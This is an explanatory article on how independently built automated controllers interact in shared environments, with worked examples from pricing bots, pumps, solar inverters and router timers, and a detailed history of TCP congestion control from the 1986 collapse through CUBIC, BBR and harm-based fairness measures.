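# Shared rules that keep independently built automated systems stable

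## Why separately sound controllers can fail together

Shared rules for automated systems are the agreements, technical standards and laws that limit how machines with different makers and owners may act on something they all use. They govern how fast computers send data over the internet, how solar panels respond to a disturbance on the electricity grid, what a trading program must check before it sends an order, and when a Wi-Fi router may transmit. These machines are controllers, meaning automated systems that measure something, compare it with a target and act to change it, as a thermostat does. Their shared environment is the network, grid, market, radio band or online service on which many controllers with different owners act at once. Some of these environments now also include AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan, act through tools and react to the results with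 little human input.

A controller that shows no faults when tested alone may still contribute to a failure once enough other controllers act alongside it. This is the main reason for having shared rules.

### Feedback, gain, delay and coupling

A controller works in a feedback loop. It takes a reading and acts on it, and the action changes the next reading, which guides the next action. The controller's gain is how strongly it corrects for an error of a given size, and the delay is the time between an action and its visible effect. In a shower where the water takes several seconds to change temperature, a person who turns the tap hard, feels no change and turns it again ends up with water that is too hot, then overcorrects and makes it too cold. According to IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, a loop needs enough gain to remove its error, but it oscillates if it corrects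 faster than the system can respond.

If two showers share one small boiler, each bather's adjustment changes the temperature of the other's water, and the other then adjusts too. This is an example of coupling, in which one controller's action changes what another controller measures, even though no message passes between them and neither owner needs to know that the other exists.

Two automated rules that are harmless separately can become unstable when each responds to the other. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Eisen described how this happened with two booksellers' pricing programs. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, just low enough to be the cheaper offer. The rival's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that this second seller had no copy in stock and wanted a margin to cover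 buying one. The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by roughly 27%. An out-of-print textbook, with used copies on sale from $35.54, reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed, and the next day one of the prices dropped to $106.23. Neither program had a price ceiling, though either rule would have worked well against a rival whose price stayed fixed.

### Seven pumps on one tank

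The booksellers' programs at least wanted different things. Trouble can also arise among identical controllers that all aim at the same, correct target.

Suppose several firms each own a pump on a shared tank, and every pump can add or drain water. Once a minute, each pump reads the level and corrects 0.3 of the gap between that level and the target. If the tank is 100 litres short, a single pump adds 30 litres, leaving a gap of 70. A minute later it adds 21, leaving 49. With *n* pumps acting on the same reading, the combined correction is 0.3*n* of the gap, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.3*n*.

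| Pumps | Factor per step | Gap after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 70 | 49 | 34 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.8 | −80 | 64 | −51 | 11 |
| 7 | −1.1 | −110 | 121 | −133 | 259 |

*Gap in litres, starting from 100 litres short. A minus sign means the tank is too full.*

Three pumps do better than one. Six overshoot at every step, but each swing is smaller than the last and the tank settles. Seven pumps add 210 litres when 100 are missing, then drain 231 litres when the tank is 110 too full, and the swings keep growing. All seven are the same unaltered model and would pass the same test. Removing any one of them would let the tank settle again, so it makes little sense to single one out as faulty.

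The swings grow once the combined gain, 0.3*n*, passes 2. If every pump had a gain of 0.15, up to thirteen could share the tank before the swings began to grow. The safe setting for one pump therefore depends on how many others share the tank, which its builder cannot know in advance. A wide safety margin would slow correction. A lone pump with a gain of 0.1 would still be 35 litres short after ten steps, against 3 litres for the original design. Delay also contributes to the swings. If the seven pumps took turns, each reading the level after the previous one had finished, a single round would cut the shortfall from 100 litres to about 8 with no overshoot.

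Solar inverters are a close real counterpart. An inverter converts a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, and it can also slightly raise or lower the local voltage. In the simplest scheme, each inverter corrects in proportion to the voltage error at its own connection. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) shows that, for stability, the gain (the size of the correction relative to the error) must shrink as the network becomes more sensitive to the inverters' combined action, so the scheme is more likely to become unstable on large networks. According to *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017), inverters on long rural lines need gentler settings, especially near the far end, and giving them all the same setting risks instability. In the simulations of *Interaction Between Coordinated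 and Droop Control PV Inverters* (2020), adding more self-correcting inverters led to instability above 70% solar penetration. A slower response could have damped the swings but would have violated the response curve that each inverter had to follow, so an inverter could meet its individual specification and still make the group less stable.

Beyond these calculations, there is field evidence from the West Murray Zone, a sunny region of south-eastern Australia far from the large power stations that steady the grid. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system, has recorded voltage swings there at 17 cycles per second since 2020. For AEMO's *Analysis of Sub-synchronous Oscillations in West Murray Zone Power System in Australia* (2025), engineers modelled three solar farms separately and together. Under weak sunlight, the first two farms gave the grid a resonance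 at 23 cycles per second, and the swings died away on their own. Connecting the third farm, also under weak sunlight, moved the resonance to 17 cycles per second, and the swings no longer died away. With the other two farms switched off, the third still produced swings, but they slowly faded.

West Murray is a less clear example than the tank, because AEMO identified the third farm as the main contributor, and new control settings there removed that farm's resonance. The swings were also small, at most 2.2% of the voltage from peak to trough. But tests of each farm on a simple model grid would not have found the problem, because they showed instability only on a grid much weaker than the real one. Shah, Lu and Modi (2024) point out in *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* that a test that replaces the rest of the network with a simple stand-in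 cannot reveal how a device interacts with its neighbours.

### A thousand devices with one cut-off

Controllers can also fail together through a synchronised response, in which they do the same thing at the same moment because they share a threshold, a timer or a model.

A thousand devices might each feed 5 kilowatts into a grid and switch off when a reading they share climbs too high. If their makers chose different cut-offs, spread evenly over a hundred small steps, each step upward switches off ten devices, or 50 kilowatts, which may be enough to bring the reading back down. If all thousand have the same cut-off, they all switch off when the reading reaches it, and the grid loses 5 megawatts at once. The reading falls, the devices switch back on together, and the cycle can start again. As a group, the devices act like a single controller with no gain below the cut-off and enormous gain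 at it, even though that cut-off may be sensible for any one of them. German solar inverters once had such a common cut-off, at a grid frequency of 50.2 hertz.

Devices can synchronise even without a common trigger. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied routers, the machines that pass internet traffic along, that sent updates to their neighbours at regular intervals. In 1988 they had seen routers on their own laboratory's network, each with a 120-second timer, synchronise completely within hours of a restart. A router restarts its timer only after processing its own update and any that arrive meanwhile, so two routers whose updates overlap restart their timers together. The resulting cluster takes longer over each round than a lone router does, so it drifts relative to the others and absorbs them one by one.

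In Floyd and Jacobson's model, adding a single router could tip the traffic from fully scattered to fully synchronised. Preventing this took a surprising amount of randomness in the timers. Routers that needed about 0.3 seconds to process an update had to vary their timers by at least a second. Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronised updates were causing trouble on the wider internet. They warned more broadly that weakly coupled systems tend towards synchrony, so a designer who repairs one instance by changing a fixed timetable will probably create another.

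Lawmakers have since required random delays for electric vehicle chargers in Britain. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study by Sygensys for Britain's grid operator, uses a forecast of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If just 2% of them started charging at once on 7-kilowatt home chargers, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts, and a cheap night tariff that begins on the hour could trigger this. Sygensys develops products for this problem, but the multiplication is easy to check. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a British charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts or changes its rate, though the owner may cancel the wait. These delays spread the increase over ten minutes without reducing its total size, and Sygensys expected that price-driven charging could still produce rapid rises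 of several gigawatts.

### No single owner

If one firm owned all seven pumps, it could solve the problem by reducing their gain or fitting a single control unit. Shared rules are needed where no single firm owns all the systems. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, Maier (1998) gives two conditions for such an environment, that the components can do useful work on their own and that their owners actually run them for their own purposes. In practice, nobody can inspect, tune or switch off all the systems.

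Grid operators often cannot inspect the inverters on their networks. Manufacturers keep the control designs confidential, as Shah and colleagues note, so the West Murray analysis had to rely on simulation models whose inner workings the operator could not see. Retuning the inverters also requires other companies' consent and labour. After an earlier oscillation in the same region, five solar farms totalling more than 350 megawatts ran at half output for over seven months, as pv magazine's *Grid constraints threaten to curtail more than 1 GW of solar projects* (2020) reported. AEMO had the authority to impose that limit but could not change the inverters' settings itself. AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020) credits the repair to the five farms, two network companies and the inverter manufacturer, whose engineers in Germany devised the new settings. Before AEMO lifted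 the limits, the teams ran 12 local tests and four network-wide tests in five days.

The internet has weaker authorities still. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes its technical standards, "has no power to enforce them", in Maier's words. The only defence left is for large network operators to refuse traffic from those who misbehave, and Maier thought the internet rather bad at this. Owners therefore have to benefit from cooperating, so a rule that works only if everybody is generous will not last.

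### Rules on format and rules on behaviour

Most technical standards are format standards, which set how messages or connections are laid out so that machines from different makers can work together. They don't cover how much or how fast a machine may act. Maier gives the example of digital video, where the MPEG group standardised what a player needs to decode a film but left the encoding open so that firms could keep competing over it. The tank's seven pumps could exchange flawless messages in an agreed format and still drive the level up and down, because the danger lies in the size and timing of their corrections. This suggests that Maier went too far in claiming that the interfaces are the whole architecture in a system without an owner.

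A behavioural norm fills that gap by setting out how each system must act towards the others. Builders with no common owner either agree on the norm among themselves or have it imposed on them. One document may contain both sorts of rule. Floyd (2000) explains in *Congestion Control Principles*, an IETF statement of good practice, that a standard for sending data covers both the information the two ends exchange and the behaviour on which everyone's performance depends. In TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, the rules on behaviour include a requirement to send less after the network drops a packet of data.

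Behavioural norms take different forms, and all the cases that follow involve a choice among them. One form is a prescribed algorithm, which specifies exactly what each machine must do. For example, every pump might be required to correct by 0.1 of the gap. This rule would keep up to 19 pumps stable and make the group's behaviour easy to calculate. However, it would slow down a lone pump for no benefit, and any flaw in the algorithm would be in every machine. The British charging delay is largely of this type.

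A performance-based requirement specifies a device's external response and leaves its internal design open. For the tank, it could bar any pump from moving the level by more than a tenth of the gap in one minute. Floyd took this approach to new ways of sending data. They need not copy TCP's procedure as long as they slow down when the network is congested and, over the long run, use no more bandwidth than TCP would under the same conditions. This gives builders more freedom, but someone has to measure the result and decide what counts as the same conditions.

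Other rules do not restrict how a controller makes corrections, but require its owner to test it or be able to stop it. A pump's owner might have to run a conformity test, operating the pump beside twenty simulated pumps before connecting it, or fit a kill switch that cancels whatever the pump is doing and prevents it from restarting. These rules suit machines whose behaviour nobody can write down in advance. However, a test catches only the combinations that somebody thought to try, and a kill switch helps only after trouble has begun and a person or program has noticed it.

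Four fields have the longest experience with such rules. On the internet, each computer decides how fast to send data over links it shares with other people's computers, and the congestion collapse of 1986 led to the first widely adopted norms. In electricity grids, inverters from many manufacturers have to support the same voltage and frequency without all reacting at the same instant. On stock exchanges, competing firms' trading algorithms respond to prices that their own orders move, and regulators require the firms to check and test the algorithms and be ready to halt them. In unlicensed radio bands, where anyone may transmit without buying spectrum rights, Wi-Fi and mobile-phone equipment have to take turns on the same channels.

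## The 1986 internet congestion collapse and the rules that ended it

In the congestion collapse of 1986, computers brought shared links almost to a halt even though the messages they exchanged were correctly formatted. A computer on the internet cuts its data into packets, which pass through a chain of gateways, now called routers. Each gateway queues packets until the next link is free and drops new arrivals when the queue is full. TCP recovers lost data by having the receiving computer acknowledge what arrives and the sender retransmit any packet that isn't acknowledged before a timer expires. A limit called the window caps how much unacknowledged data the sender may have in transit.

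In the original design, the receiving computer set the window to protect its own memory. Floyd points out that the specification had no rule for shrinking the window when the network was congested. Each sender was therefore a controller that worked to get its data acknowledged regardless of the load on the links it shared.

### Nagle's warning

Nagle (1984) described the danger in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (RFC 896), almost three years before the 1986 collapse. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, which ran a private network joining four Ford sites in Michigan, California and England. The network's links ranged from 1,200 to 10 million bits per second, and packets often took several seconds to cross it.

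Nagle coined the term congestion collapse for a state in which more load on a network leads to less useful work. It can begin when somebody starts a large file transfer. Queues lengthen, and the round-trip time (the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement) rises faster than the senders can update their estimates of it. Once it exceeds the longest wait that a host (a computer attached to the network) allows, that host sends second copies of packets still on their way. The copies lengthen the queues, so more packets exceed the wait and hosts send more copies. Eventually the gateways' memory fills, and hosts send each packet several times before one copy gets through.

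Ford's engineers deliberately pushed their own network into congestion collapse and found that the collapsed state was stable, with throughput at a small fraction of normal. Nagle also warned against adding memory to the gateways as a remedy. Longer queues would postpone the collapse, but an even larger share of the packets would be duplicates by the time it came.

The ARPANET, the American research network at the core of the early internet, had so far avoided congestion collapse because it had plenty of spare capacity and its switching computers could hold back the hosts attached to them. Nagle thought this protection was running out as other kinds of network joined. When a Ford gateway's memory was about half full, it sent senders a warning message, and they held back new data until ten acknowledgements had arrived. Nagle opposed using dropped packets as the warning because a dropped packet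 has already used bandwidth. The memo was meant to stimulate discussion and set no standard.

### The collapse of October 1986

In October 1986 the internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, reports that throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. A 2,000-character page that had taken half a second to send now took nearly seven minutes. *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* (2018), published by ESnet, the research network that Berkeley Lab now hosts, adds that mail which used to arrive in minutes took a whole day. The ESnet article gives the lower speed as 320 bits per second, eight times Jacobson's figure, so somebody may have confused bits with bytes.

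Jacobson spent about six months on the problem with Mike Karels, who oversaw Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, known as BSD. They found one fault in the timer that determines when to resend a packet. Because of queues, the average round-trip time and its variation both grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. This factor is about 1.4 at 30% load, 4 at 75% and 10 at 90%. TCP's specification suggested waiting for twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet, which by Jacobson's estimate copes with loads of up to about 30%. At 75%, the load on the ARPANET during a later collapse, round-trip times vary by a factor of sixteen. Many packets are then late but not lost. The old timer treated them as lost, so hosts resent them and added to the load on an already overloaded network.

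New connections also overloaded slow lines. A workstation on a 10-megabit local network would send its whole window at once, so the gateway to a 56-kilobit ARPANET line received a burst of eight packets at about 200 times the speed the line could carry. Some were lost, and recovering them wasted capacity. In Internet Hall of Fame's *Van Jacobson Denies Averting Internet Meltdown in 1980s* (2012), a profile first written for Wired, Jacobson recalled that a host that lost one packet out of a dozen would send all twelve again.

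In a revised edition of the paper, issued in November 1988 under the same title, Jacobson and Karels (1988) put much of the blame on how programmers had implemented the protocols and none on the protocols themselves. That seems a little generous to the protocols, since the inadequate timer came from TCP's own specification.

### Packet conservation and slow start

The repairs start from a principle Jacobson called conservation of packets. Once a connection is running steadily with a full window, it should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The sender can do this by transmitting one packet for each acknowledgement it receives. Packets leave the slowest link on the path at that link's speed, and the acknowledgements come back with the same spacing, so the sender matches that speed without measuring it, whether the path is a satellite channel or a telephone line.

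A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it. Slow start, which took three lines of code to add, supplies them by introducing a second limit that the sender maintains, the congestion window. The window begins at one packet and grows by one with each acknowledgement, so the sender transmits one packet, then two, then four, then eight. Despite its name, slow start reaches a window of 32 packets in five round trips, and it never sends at more than twice the speed the path can carry.

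Jacobson tested slow start on two workstations connected by a path with about 20 kilobytes per second of available bandwidth. Without slow start, the connection sent almost everything at least twice and some data five times, and it used only 35% of the bandwidth, or 7 kilobytes per second. With slow start, on the same machines and path at the same time of day, it sent nothing twice. It took two seconds to get up to speed and averaged 16 kilobytes per second over the short trace, and would have averaged 19 over a full minute. The test covered only one pair of machines, but it shows that the old behaviour hurt the sender as well as its neighbours.

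### A better timer and longer waits

The new timer keeps two running figures, the average round-trip time *A* and the typical deviation from it *D*. After each new measurement *M*, the sender updates both:

- error = *M* − *A*
- *A* becomes *A* + error/8
- *D* becomes *D* + (|error| − *D*)/4
- waiting time = *A* + 2*D*

On a steady path with an average round trip of 1 second and a deviation of 0.1, the sender waits 1.2 seconds before resending, instead of the 2 seconds under the old rule, so it notices real losses sooner. If the deviation grows to 1 second, it waits 3 seconds and doesn't resend packets that are merely late. Jacobson found that this eliminated nearly all unnecessary resends. Braden (1989) reports in *Requirements for Internet Hosts* that one vendor saw the use of a 9.6-kilobit line rise from 10% to 90% after adopting the rule. When a host has sent a packet twice, it can't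 tell which copy an acknowledgement belongs to, so an algorithm by Phil Karn, an engineer at Bellcore, leaves such measurements out of the average.

A sender may have to resend a packet more than once, and must decide how long to wait between attempts. Backoff means waiting longer, or sending less, after each sign that the shared resource is overloaded. In exponential backoff, the wait grows by a constant factor, typically doubling, with each failed attempt. Jacobson and Karels argue that nothing slower will work for a host that knows neither the shape of the network nor how many others are competing for it. Gentler schemes can be stable if the number of hosts is finite and each knows the total traffic, but no internet host has that knowledge. The builders of the pumps on the shared tank also lacked this kind of knowledge. Doubling the wait compensates by reducing traffic quickly, since ten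 failed attempts cut a host's rate of resending about a thousandfold.

Even exponential backoff does not guarantee stability when the number of senders is unlimited. Jacobson acknowledged this but judged the method "good enough" for real networks, which have a finite number of users.

### Cutting by half and growing by one

Even with good timers, the senders on a path may together send more than it can carry, so each needs a sign of congestion and a rule for reacting to it. Jacobson used lost packets as the sign. Damage in transit destroyed far fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a loss almost always meant a full queue. Nagle had opposed this kind of signal, but it was available on every existing network. A rival scheme from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation required a new marker in each packet and a change to every gateway.

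When a packet is lost, the sender halves its congestion window. Otherwise, it increases the window by one packet per round trip. This rule is called additive increase with multiplicative decrease. The cut has to be proportional because queues on a congested network grow exponentially, and they stabilise only if senders reduce their traffic at least as fast. The increase has to be gentle because a network fills easily and drains slowly, so growing the window by a percentage would repeatedly overshoot the network's capacity.

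Jacobson had weaker reasons for the exact numbers. He justified halving the window after a packet loss by reasoning that half of a new connection's window is known to be safe, since slow start has just doubled it, and that an established connection that loses a packet has probably just begun sharing the link with one new connection. He called this argument "handwaving" and thought the one-packet increase was almost certainly too large.

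The rule works together with slow start. A sender that times out with a window of 16 packets records 8 as its threshold, cuts its window to 1, doubles it until it reaches 8, and then increases it by one packet at a time.

To test competing traffic, Jacobson had four machines at the laboratory each send a megabyte to a partner machine at the university over one shared link, starting three seconds apart. He set the windows so that any two connections could overflow the gateway's queue, which was harsh but close to ordinary conditions on the ARPANET.

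| | Old TCP | With congestion avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of which repeats | 4,000 | 89 |
| Speed of each connection (KB/s) | 8, 5, 5, 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5, 4.5 |
| Share of link doing useful work | about 75% | almost all |

The new senders' combined rate swung above and below the link's capacity for about 20 seconds, by less each time, and then settled at it, but their shares were still unequal. Jacobson traced the difference to two receiving machines that ran older software, which acknowledged five to seven packets at a time. The senders to those machines therefore transmitted in bursts, lost packets three times as often and halved their windows more often. The group's behavior thus depended on the receivers' software as well as the senders' rule.

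### Why the shares even out

Researchers at Digital had worked on the same increase and decrease rule, and Jacobson and Karels say they copied it after hearing Raj Jain present it at an IETF meeting. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) explains why the rule moves senders towards equal shares without any sender having information about the others.

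Suppose two senders use 80 and 20 units of a link that can carry 100. Both lose packets and halve their rates, to 40 and 10. That leaves 50 units free, and since both senders speed up at the same pace, each gains 25 before the link is full again.

| Stage | Sender A | Sender B | Gap | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.74 |
| Both grow by 25 | 65 | 35 | 30 | 0.92 |
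| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Both grow by 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 0.98 |

*Fairness is Chiu and Jain's index, the square of the total divided by the number of senders times the sum of the squares. It is 1 when all shares are equal.*

When both senders halve their rates, the gap between them also halves, but the ratio stays the same. When both then increase their rates by the same amount, the gap stays the same while the total rises, so the ratio moves closer to 1:1. After five rounds, the gap is less than 2 units.

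The other simple combinations don't do this. If both senders grew and shrank by equal amounts, the gap of 60 would never close. If both grew and shrank by equal percentages, A would always have four times as much as B. Growing by equal percentages and shrinking by equal amounts would widen the gap. If A and B each gave up 10 units, leaving 70 and 10, and then grew by a quarter, they would end at 87.5 and 12.5.

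Chiu and Jain preferred simple rules to more complex ones that might converge faster, because the complex ones usually need settings matched to the link's capacity or the largest number of users. Halving needs no such settings, because it cuts total traffic in half however many senders there are. The growth step depends more on the number of senders, because if a thousand senders each add one packet, the total grows by a thousand.

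The proof also assumes that all senders get the same signal at the same moment and react together. Chiu and Jain say they cannot guarantee convergence if delays differ drastically, as they do on the real internet. A sender with a 50-millisecond round trip adds four packets in the time that a sender with a 200-millisecond round trip adds one. The result also covers only senders that follow the same rule, so fairness between different algorithms needed a separate standard.

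### From Berkeley Unix to every host

Karels's group put the new algorithms into BSD Unix, which had become the de facto standard on the ARPANET, according to the Internet Hall of Fame profile. Anyone who installed the new version got the algorithms too, usually without having to choose them.

Nobody had to approve the change because it was made entirely in the computers at the ends of the connection. The gateways kept dropping packets as before, the message format stayed the same, and new hosts could talk to old ones. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* adds that there were few operating systems to change and that only a small community could change them. Those conditions would be hard to reproduce today.

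Self-interest also favoured the repairs, some more than others. Slow start and the new timer immediately benefited the host that adopted them. In the old traces, senders lost a quarter of the link to needless copies. Jacobson observed that if they had resent only the packets that were really lost, they would have filled the link and been "anti-social but not self-destructive". Hosts had less incentive to halve their windows, because a host that kept its window while its neighbours halved theirs could gain at their expense. Jacobson expected future gateways to drop most of such a host's packets.

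In October 1989 the IETF made the practice compulsory in *Requirements for Internet Hosts* (RFC 1122), which Braden edited. Its passage on Jacobson's slow start and congestion avoidance includes the sentence "A TCP MUST implement this algorithm." The capitalized "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, and a program that fails one does not comply. The document also required the new timer, Karn's algorithm and exponential backoff. Some of the people who had written and deployed the code also helped write the rule. Braden thanks Karels as one of its most dedicated contributors and lists Jacobson among the others, alongside engineers from Digital, Cray and Sun.

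The document set no penalties for noncompliance. Braden admits that most existing software failed the document's requirements in some way, and warns vendors that news of bad software travels fast among internet users. The BSD code was already in circulation, so the requirement mostly confirmed a change under way and gave other vendors a standard to measure their software against.

The rules' effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the network would have behaved in the late 1980s without them. Floyd credits them with preventing collapse. Systems Approach also gives them much of the credit, though its author heard customers of the router maker Cisco still describing catastrophic congestion in 1995. Jacobson told Wired that he and Karels had been fixing performance problems in a network that was working. That is hard to reconcile with his own paper, which reports that throughput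 fell to 40 bits per second. The traces support the narrower claim that the new rules let a congested link carry useful traffic.

The IETF has revised the text several times. RFC 1122 had only pointed to a conference paper, so RFC Editor's *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms* later set out the procedures themselves. It also covered fast retransmit, in which a sender infers a loss from repeated acknowledgements instead of waiting for the timer. The next edition, RFC Editor's *TCP Congestion Control*, lets a sender be more cautious than the algorithms but says it "MUST NOT be more aggressive". Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009) kept the same four algorithms in *TCP Congestion Control*.

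All these documents cover TCP, but a program can send data without it. Floyd simulated three TCP connections sharing a 1.5-megabit link with one sender that never slowed down. Most of that sender's packets crossed the shared link and were then dropped at a slower link beyond it. As that sender's rate rose, the TCP connections slowed down as the rules required, and the share of the shared link's capacity carrying data that reached its destination fell from 99% to 11%.

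## TCP-friendliness and its replacement by a test of harm

By 2000, more and more audio and video programs were sending data without TCP, and so without its congestion rules. In Floyd's simulation, the unresponsive sender gained nothing by refusing to slow down. Its last link could carry only 128 kilobits per second, so it never delivered more than 8.4% of the shared link's capacity, however fast it sent. The three TCP connections together delivered 38% of that capacity when it sent at about half the shared link's speed, but only 2.4% when it sent at 131% of that speed.

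Floyd also worried about senders that would be deliberately aggressive because they would benefit from it. A vendor could write a TCP that backed off less than the standard required and sell it as a "faster TCP". Competitors would have to do the same, and each round would weaken congestion avoidance until the internet was permanently congested. Applications could compete in the same way without modifying TCP by opening several connections to one server, as some web browsers had already done. The web standard of the time recommended that browsers keep at most two connections to any server.

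The IETF's defence was to make designers justify new protocols. Its reviewers had warned that any protocol for sending one stream to many receivers would "face a great burden of proof" if it was more aggressive than TCP, and Floyd expected the same to hold for other new protocols.

### A formula for TCP's share

A sender that meets Floyd's condition is called TCP-friendly (Floyd's word is "TCP-compatible"). It slows down under congestion and, in steady state, uses no more bandwidth than TCP would at the same loss rate, round-trip time and packet size. A short calculation gives TCP's bandwidth from those three values.

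Suppose that under Reno, the standard algorithm, the window peaks at *W* packets before each halving.

- One cycle lasts *W*/2 round trips at an average window of ¾*W*, so the sender transmits about ⅜*W*² packets.
- It loses one of them, so the loss rate is *p* = 8/(3*W*²), which means *W* = √(8/(3*p*)).
- The average window is therefore √(3/2)/√*p*, or about 1.22/√*p* packets.

The sender transmits one window per round trip, which gives

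rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (round-trip time × √*p*)

With packets of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 100 milliseconds and 1% loss, the window swings between about 8 and 16 packets. Each cycle carries about 100 packets and loses one, and the rate comes to 1.4 megabits per second. A video program can measure its own loss and round-trip time and stay below that figure without copying the rise and fall of TCP's window, which would make the picture quality jump about. (The formula leaves out timeouts, so it flatters TCP when losses are heavy.)

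TCP-friendliness is attractive as a rule because it specifies the result but leaves the method open, and because anyone who can measure loss and delay can check compliance. But it has drawn three lasting objections.

One problem with TCP-friendliness is that it penalises long and fast paths. Doubling the round-trip time halves the permitted rate. To reach 10 gigabits per second over a 100-millisecond path, a sender can lose no more than one packet in about five billion, or one every hour and a half. Real paths usually lose more than that, so a compliant sender leaves capacity idle even when no other traffic needs it. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, argue that a new algorithm should not count as unfair for using bandwidth that TCP could not have used by itself.

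Another objection is that the formula applies to connections, but congestion affects users. If one program opens five connections and its neighbour opens one, all six can obey the formula while the first program takes five-sixths of the link. The internet engineer Bob Briscoe argued in 2007 that equal rates per connection were the wrong goal, and that fairness should concern the burdens that people and firms impose on one another. Floyd had already guessed that a pair of computers would often be a better unit than a connection, and called the choice partly a question of policy. Researchers mostly kept comparing connections, which are far easier to count.

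The third is that the rule turns TCP's faults into requirements. Reno finds a path's capacity by filling the queue until it overflows, which delays everybody else's packets, and it favours connections with short round trips. Ware and colleagues point out that nobody chose that bias as a goal. Some engineers defend it, however, arguing that long paths use more of the network. *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays*, by Illick, Roger and colleagues, still describes round-trip times as fundamental to how competing connections divide a link.

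TCP's dominance also put less aggressive designs at a disadvantage. In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues give the example of Vegas, a 1994 algorithm that promised shorter delays. Vegas senders shared a link well with one another but got poor throughput when competing with Reno and its relatives, and the algorithm was abandoned.

### CUBIC and BBR spread without approval

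The two algorithms that now dominate web servers both went into wide use before the IETF reviewed them. The first, CUBIC, grows its window according to the time since the last loss, while Reno goes by the number of round trips, so long paths slow CUBIC much less. It also cuts its window by only 30% after a loss. Its designers published it in 2008 and still called it TCP-friendly. Linux's developers made it their default, and it carried a significant fraction of TCP connections before anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. The IETF published a description in 2017 and made CUBIC a proposed standard in 2023.

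CUBIC still treats packet loss as its sign of congestion, which limits its throughput. According to *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), it can sustain 10 gigabits per second over a 100-millisecond path only if losses are more than 40 seconds apart. At 1% loss, it can reach at most 3 megabits per second on that path, regardless of the link's capacity.

Jacobson and others at Google designed BBR to avoid this dependence on loss. A BBR sender tracks the highest rate at which the network has recently delivered its data and the shortest round-trip time of the last ten seconds. Multiplying the two gives the amount of data that fills the path without forming a queue, which is 250 kilobytes at 50 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds. The sender paces its packets close to the measured rate, limits the data in transit to a small multiple of that amount, and occasionally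 sends faster to check for more bandwidth. Google added BBR to Linux in 2016 and adopted it for its own services, and a draft reached the IETF in 2018.

The first version, BBRv1, had two serious faults. It caused sustained packet loss when several BBRv1 connections shared a link with a fairly small queue (less than about one and a half times the amount of data that fills the path), and it could take far more than an equal share of a link when competing with CUBIC connections. In a test that Google reported to the IETF, one BBR connection took 40% of a link and left 60% to a single CUBIC connection, which looked more than fair. Other researchers repeated the test with 16 CUBIC connections. Philip and colleagues recount that the BBR connection still took 40%, and each CUBIC connection got less than 4%. An equal split would have given each of the 17 connections about 6%.

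BBRv1 did not treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion. When the queue overflowed, the CUBIC senders cut their windows and the BBR sender carried on, so each additional CUBIC connection took its bandwidth mostly from the other CUBIC connections. A test with only one competing connection could not reveal this.

Google responded with a second version and then a third, BBRv3. A BBRv3 sender cuts back by 30% after a round trip with losses, tolerates at most 2% loss when it probes for more bandwidth, and tries to leave some room for other traffic. However, these changes reach only the machines whose owners install them. By 2025 all of Google's sites had BBRv3, but Linux still contained the first version, according to Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*. That autumn, Ahsan (2025) asked for news of a revised release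 in the forum thread *BBR v3 latest status*, and Neal Cardwell of Google replied that the team had nothing to announce and that the IETF draft was one focus of its work.

### Measuring harm

The older tests did not clearly show what was wrong with BBRv1. It was not TCP-friendly, but neither was CUBIC on the paths it was built for. Researchers usually reported Jain's fairness index, the measure that Chiu and Jain had used, which does not show which algorithm gets the larger share. If a new algorithm takes 90 megabits per second of a 100-megabit link and leaves 10 to an old one, the index is 0.61. It is also 0.61 if the shares are reversed, although then only the person who chose the new algorithm has reason to complain.

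Ware and colleagues proposed in 2019 to ask a different question, namely how much worse off existing traffic becomes when the newcomer arrives. They call the answer harm and calculate it on a scale from 0 to 1:

- for throughput, where more is better, harm = (alone − together) / alone
- for delay, where less is better, harm = (together − alone) / together

In one example, Alice is on a video call that runs at 15 megabits per second with a delay of 40 milliseconds. Her roommate Charlie starts a large download, and the call drops to 10 megabits per second while its delay rises to 50 milliseconds. Charlie's download causes a throughput harm of 0.33 and a delay harm of 0.2. The same calculation works for lost packets or page load time. A connection that could never use its full share suffers no harm when another connection takes the part it couldn't use.

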